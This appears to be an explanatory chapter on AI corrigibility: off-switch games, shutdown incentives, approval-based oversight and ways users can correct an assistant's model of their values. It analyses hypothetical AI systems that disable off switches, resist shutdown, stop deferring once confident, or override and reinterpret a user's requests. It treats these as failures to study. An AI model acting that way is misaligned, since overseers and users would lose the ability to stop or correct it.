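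Suppose a robot's action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, and the robot does better by not disabling its off switch.

In general, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

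Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If she always judges the action correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Letting a person decide whether to switch it off helps the robot only if her decision depends on what the robot's action is worth. If lightning triggered the switch instead, the robot would learn nothing about the action from being switched off, and it would do at least as well by deciding alone.

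People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch. Suppose the human in the numerical example gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Asking a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
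| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.18 |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 3.76 |

At 60 per cent confidence, the robot should still ask. At 99 per cent, asking would gain 0.05 on average by occasionally stopping a bad action, but lose 0.20 on average by blocking about one good action in 20, so the robot acts without asking. With these payoffs, it stops asking once its confidence passes 96 per cent.

A similar trade-off appears when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

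Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is useful when the robot is uncertain and her decisions reflect the action's value. It becomes less useful as the robot becomes more confident in its guess.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot becomes less useful if designers try to keep it asking by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, because it can no longer tell which action to propose. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

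### Asking and then ignoring the answer

Even a low error rate in a person's answers can lead a robot to stop asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a customer. The assistant treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, which makes it 90 per cent likely that she would want it. If her answers are misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value. Her answers might be misleading because of a bad connection, self-deception or strategic behaviour.

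Neth also distinguishes deferring to someone from learning what she thinks. In the off-switch game, waiting hands the decision to the human, so the robot can't carry on after hearing "no". An assistant that could hear the customer's answer and then decide for itself would lose nothing by listening, but if her answers were misleading 2 per cent of the time, it would book the hotel whatever she said. So an assistant could consult Maya before every comment without ever deferring to her.

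Some machines might not have a reason to listen to the person. Designers may want a machine to give extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine can sometimes do better by its own standards if it refuses information that takes no effort to get, because the information might mislead it.

Neth concludes that the game doesn't solve the problem it was designed for. It was appealing because the machine would defer to people, so designers would not have to specify people's values correctly. But if deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about those values, designers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

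### What happens as the machine learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a person who gives a robot a series of orders and sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that inferred her preferences from the orders did better for her than one that followed every order. It also obeyed her less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best by her preferences.

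That outcome depends on the robot having the right features. When the researchers left some out, it obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. A learner with no feature for the specific advice Maya likes therefore misreads her choices and also disobeys her orders too often.

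Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect that features are missing from its model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether any reward function in its model would make each order the best choice. If none would, the model probably lacks something the person cares about. If the robot finds many such orders, it continues to obey. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the model was complete.

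### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

A machine can have reason to act without asking even if the person never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

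| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two can average 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for version 2.0. The user does worse in the first case because she can't see the code, not because she reasons badly.

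If the assistant has observed something the person has not, the obvious remedy is to tell her. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to her at no loss. But allowing limited messages can sometimes make the best policy less deferential than allowing none. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that guarantee an assistance-game machine will shut down when it should. These include that the machine knows what the person has observed and that she never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

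### Is this respect for her authority?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. Critics call a more general version of this problem "fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned everything it can about what people value, it has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off.

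People need the off switch most when a machine has learned the wrong values, so it doesn't help to reply that a machine with the right values doesn't need correcting. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in specifying the possible rewards can remove the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Similarly, an assistant convinced that Maya wanted gentle comments could dismiss her repeated requests for frank ones as attempts to seem serious.

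In the off-switch game, the machine defers to the person because her answer is useful evidence, and it stops deferring when that evidence is no longer worth the risk that she is wrong. This is different from respecting her authority. A surgeon must accept a patient's refusal of an operation even if the surgeon is certain that the operation would help and learns nothing new about it from the refusal.

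A designer could have the machine count people's wish to decide for themselves as part of the reward, but their right to decide would then be one more preference that a large enough benefit could outweigh. In the 99 per cent case, asking the fallible judge was worse than acting by 0.15. If being asked were worth 0.2 to her, the machine would ask. But if the action's payoffs were ten times larger, the gap would be 1.5, and the machine would act without asking her.

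### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano proposed designs based on approval, in which the machine chooses the action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it, rather than the action it expects to lead to the best result. Most overseers would give disabling an off switch a very low rating, so the machine has no reason to disable it, even if it is confident that the result would be good.

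Approval can also cover how the machine reaches a decision. Maya might enjoy a gentle comment but disapprove of the assistant going against her request when it chose it. A learner that scores only the comment would miss her objection.

The assistant can't ask her to rate every possible action, so it has to predict most of her ratings from a model of her, which again treats her judgement as data. If it wrongly predicts that she would approve, it will override her while treating the action as approved. She can also rate an action only as well as she understands it, so an assistant that describes its plans attractively could win approval for bad ones. The design protects her best if her actual "no" always stops the action, whatever the assistant predicted. That takes little effort if the assistant asks only about important decisions, but a great deal if it asks about every comment.

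### Making deference a rule

Another approach is to make a machine accept correction regardless of what it believes about people's values. Researchers call such a machine corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2015 definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Carey argues for guarantees that rest on as few assumptions as possible, such as the assumption that one small verified module works correctly. The machine would then follow a shutdown command even if its model of the reward was wrong.

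*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two ways to remove a machine's reason to resist shutdown. Designers can adjust the reward so that the machine is indifferent between being shut down and continuing to run, or they can build it to plan as if nobody would ever shut it down. Neither method gives the machine a reason to prevent something else from breaking its off switch.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed why it is hard to keep a machine with ordinary preferences neutral about whether its shutdown button is pressed, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available, and the agent cares only about the likely results of its actions. It will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and it will press the button itself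 if it prefers what it expects to happen when somebody does.

Thornley proposes giving the agent preferential gaps, like the one Maya had between a frank comment and a gentle one. The agent would have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, so it would have no reason to give anything up to stay on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also requires the machine's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about outcomes.

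An off switch lets a person stop an assistant but not correct it. If Maya switches hers off, she stops its gentle comments without getting frank ones instead. The 2015 definition of corrigibility also gives authority to a system's creators, so a perfectly corrigible assistant could follow the company's corrections and ignore Maya's.

A machine that had to follow every order would give its user more control, but Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that it would be less useful and possibly unsafe. They add that machines can also refuse wrongly, so operators should not always accept a refusal.

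For essay comments, the rule could be that Maya's latest request stands until she changes it, which she could do in a sentence. The assistant could not override the request or treat it merely as data, however confident it was in its model of her. But it would still decide which comments count as frank, so it could reinterpret what she asked for.

### A profile the person can edit

Maya can correct the assistant's model of her only if she knows what it contains. The assistant could keep its conclusions in a plain-language profile, such as "Maya prefers gentle comments. She usually writes late at night." She could then replace the first sentence with "Be frank about my argument, even when I seem to like gentle comments."

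Her edit takes effect with the next comment if the assistant treats the profile as instructions, but may change very little if the assistant treats it as a summary of the evidence. Suppose the assistant assigns a 95 per cent probability to her valuing gentleness, and its model assumes that someone who values frankness is four times as likely to make such an edit. After the edit, the probability is still 83 per cent. The assistant might even put the deleted sentence back after her next few clicks. Designers could prevent this by locking anything she has written herself.

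Designers would also have to make sure the profile affects what the assistant does. A model might write an accurate sentence about Maya and then respond to patterns in her messages that the sentence doesn't mention. They could test for this by reversing the sentence's meaning and checking whether the assistant's comments change.

People seem willing to correct a text when they are shown it, as many participants in the two-year follow-up to PRISM did with their own earlier statements. But that study doesn't show whether editing a profile leads to better replies.

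A profile lets a person replace the assistant's description of her with her own words, which directly answers the objection that the assistant redescribes her. Reading a few sentences takes little effort, but a false statement is easier to notice than a missing one. Maya would have to realise for herself that the profile contains nothing about specific advice.

### Values drafted in conversation

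An interview could help someone who doesn't know what to write. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the interview method described earlier, the language model drafts a short card listing what the person pays attention to, and she can ask for changes before she accepts it. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, who introduced the method in 2024, tried it with 500 Americans on three divisive questions. Of the participants, 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. That doesn't show the cards were accurate, since participants in the chatbot study also recognised themselves in very general answers.

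Participants have more say over how the system describes their values than they would with a fixed questionnaire, and they can give reasons on the card. But the system doesn't have to follow a card just because the person has accepted it. Other participants judge which values are wiser, and they may prefer a different card. That may be a fair way to decide how a public system should talk about abortion, but Maya's essays are her own concern. For a personal assistant, designers could keep the interview, leave out the comparison with other people's values and let her card guide the comments she receives. She would still have to spend time on the interview and check the draft card carefully.

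In their later work on thick models of value, Edelman and colleagues hope for an assistant that can tell when a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" and not "longevity optimization". They also note that learning whether a person values integrity requires asking about revealing trade-offs, such as truth against kindness, and that choosing those questions already requires some understanding of integrity. They make this point about preference comparisons, but it also applies to interviews. An interviewer unfamiliar with Maya's idea of frankness may never ask the question that would reveal it.

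### Asking annotators where they stand

Annotators usually give only a rating or a ranking. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to try "reflexive annotating", which means explaining how their backgrounds shaped their judgements. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. In each, they highlighted passages, tagged them with relevant parts of their identity from a list they could add to, and wrote brief reasons. Five workers also gave interviews of about an hour.

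Different parts of a person's identity mattered for different texts. One participant related the job advertisement to her gender and the beauty advertisement to her ethnicity, so a list of demographic facts would not have shown which one shaped each judgement. People also reacted differently to the same words. The beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" pleased a woman who was unhappy with her skin, but another woman took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

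Some participants changed their minds as they reflected. One had called the job advertisement "very fair" but then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude people fluent in two languages. In ordinary annotation, only her first rating would have reached the reward model.

The tags sometimes failed to capture the reasoning. One participant wrote that the beauty advertisement could exclude people on low incomes, but tagged her comment only with gender. Some workers wrote just a word or two, perhaps because the task was too personal or took too much effort. Others found it upsetting to recall childhood experiences, or felt guilty about their own advantages.

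The task took 32 minutes on average, or 16 minutes per text including the introductory exercises. Comparing two clips of the simulated robot took only seconds. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, each fairness judgement cost about £2.40, so developers would probably have to reserve the method for a few difficult questions.

Arzberger and colleagues gave everyone the prompts and analysed the written answers qualitatively, so the study can't show how much the prompts changed people's ratings. The explanations make it harder to misdescribe what an annotator meant, which partly answers the charge of redescription. But her judgement is still data, though much richer, and developers don't have to follow her reasons. They could still average her rating with everyone else's.

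### Helping without inferring a reward

A machine could also try to help people without estimating what they value. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed assistance based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. If each action leads with certainty to a different outcome, the person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A robot could increase it by clearing boxes from a corridor, without guessing which room the person wants to enter.

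Maya's assistant could write a frank comment and a gentle one and let her open whichever she wants. It wouldn't need to know whether her past choices reflected taste or temptation. Her choice would decide which comment she read, so the assistant would have no inferred value to use as a reason to override her, and it wouldn't use her choice to predict anything.

The assistant would still need to know which outcomes count as different. One frank and one gentle comment give her two options, or 1 bit of empowerment. Five gentle comments in slightly different words give her five options, or 2.3 bits, so an assistant that counted every wording separately would offer her those. It would have to know that the difference between frank and gentle matters to her to see that the first pair gives her a more meaningful choice. An assistant can therefore redescribe her options even if it never estimates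 a reward.

Designers also have to assume that more options are good for Maya, and decide how far ahead to count them. The gambler who banned himself from the casino wanted fewer options. Maya, too, may have asked for frank comments because she doesn't want a gentle version to be available. If the assistant offers both versions every time, she will have to make 100 decisions for 100 comments, many of them late at night when she is tired.
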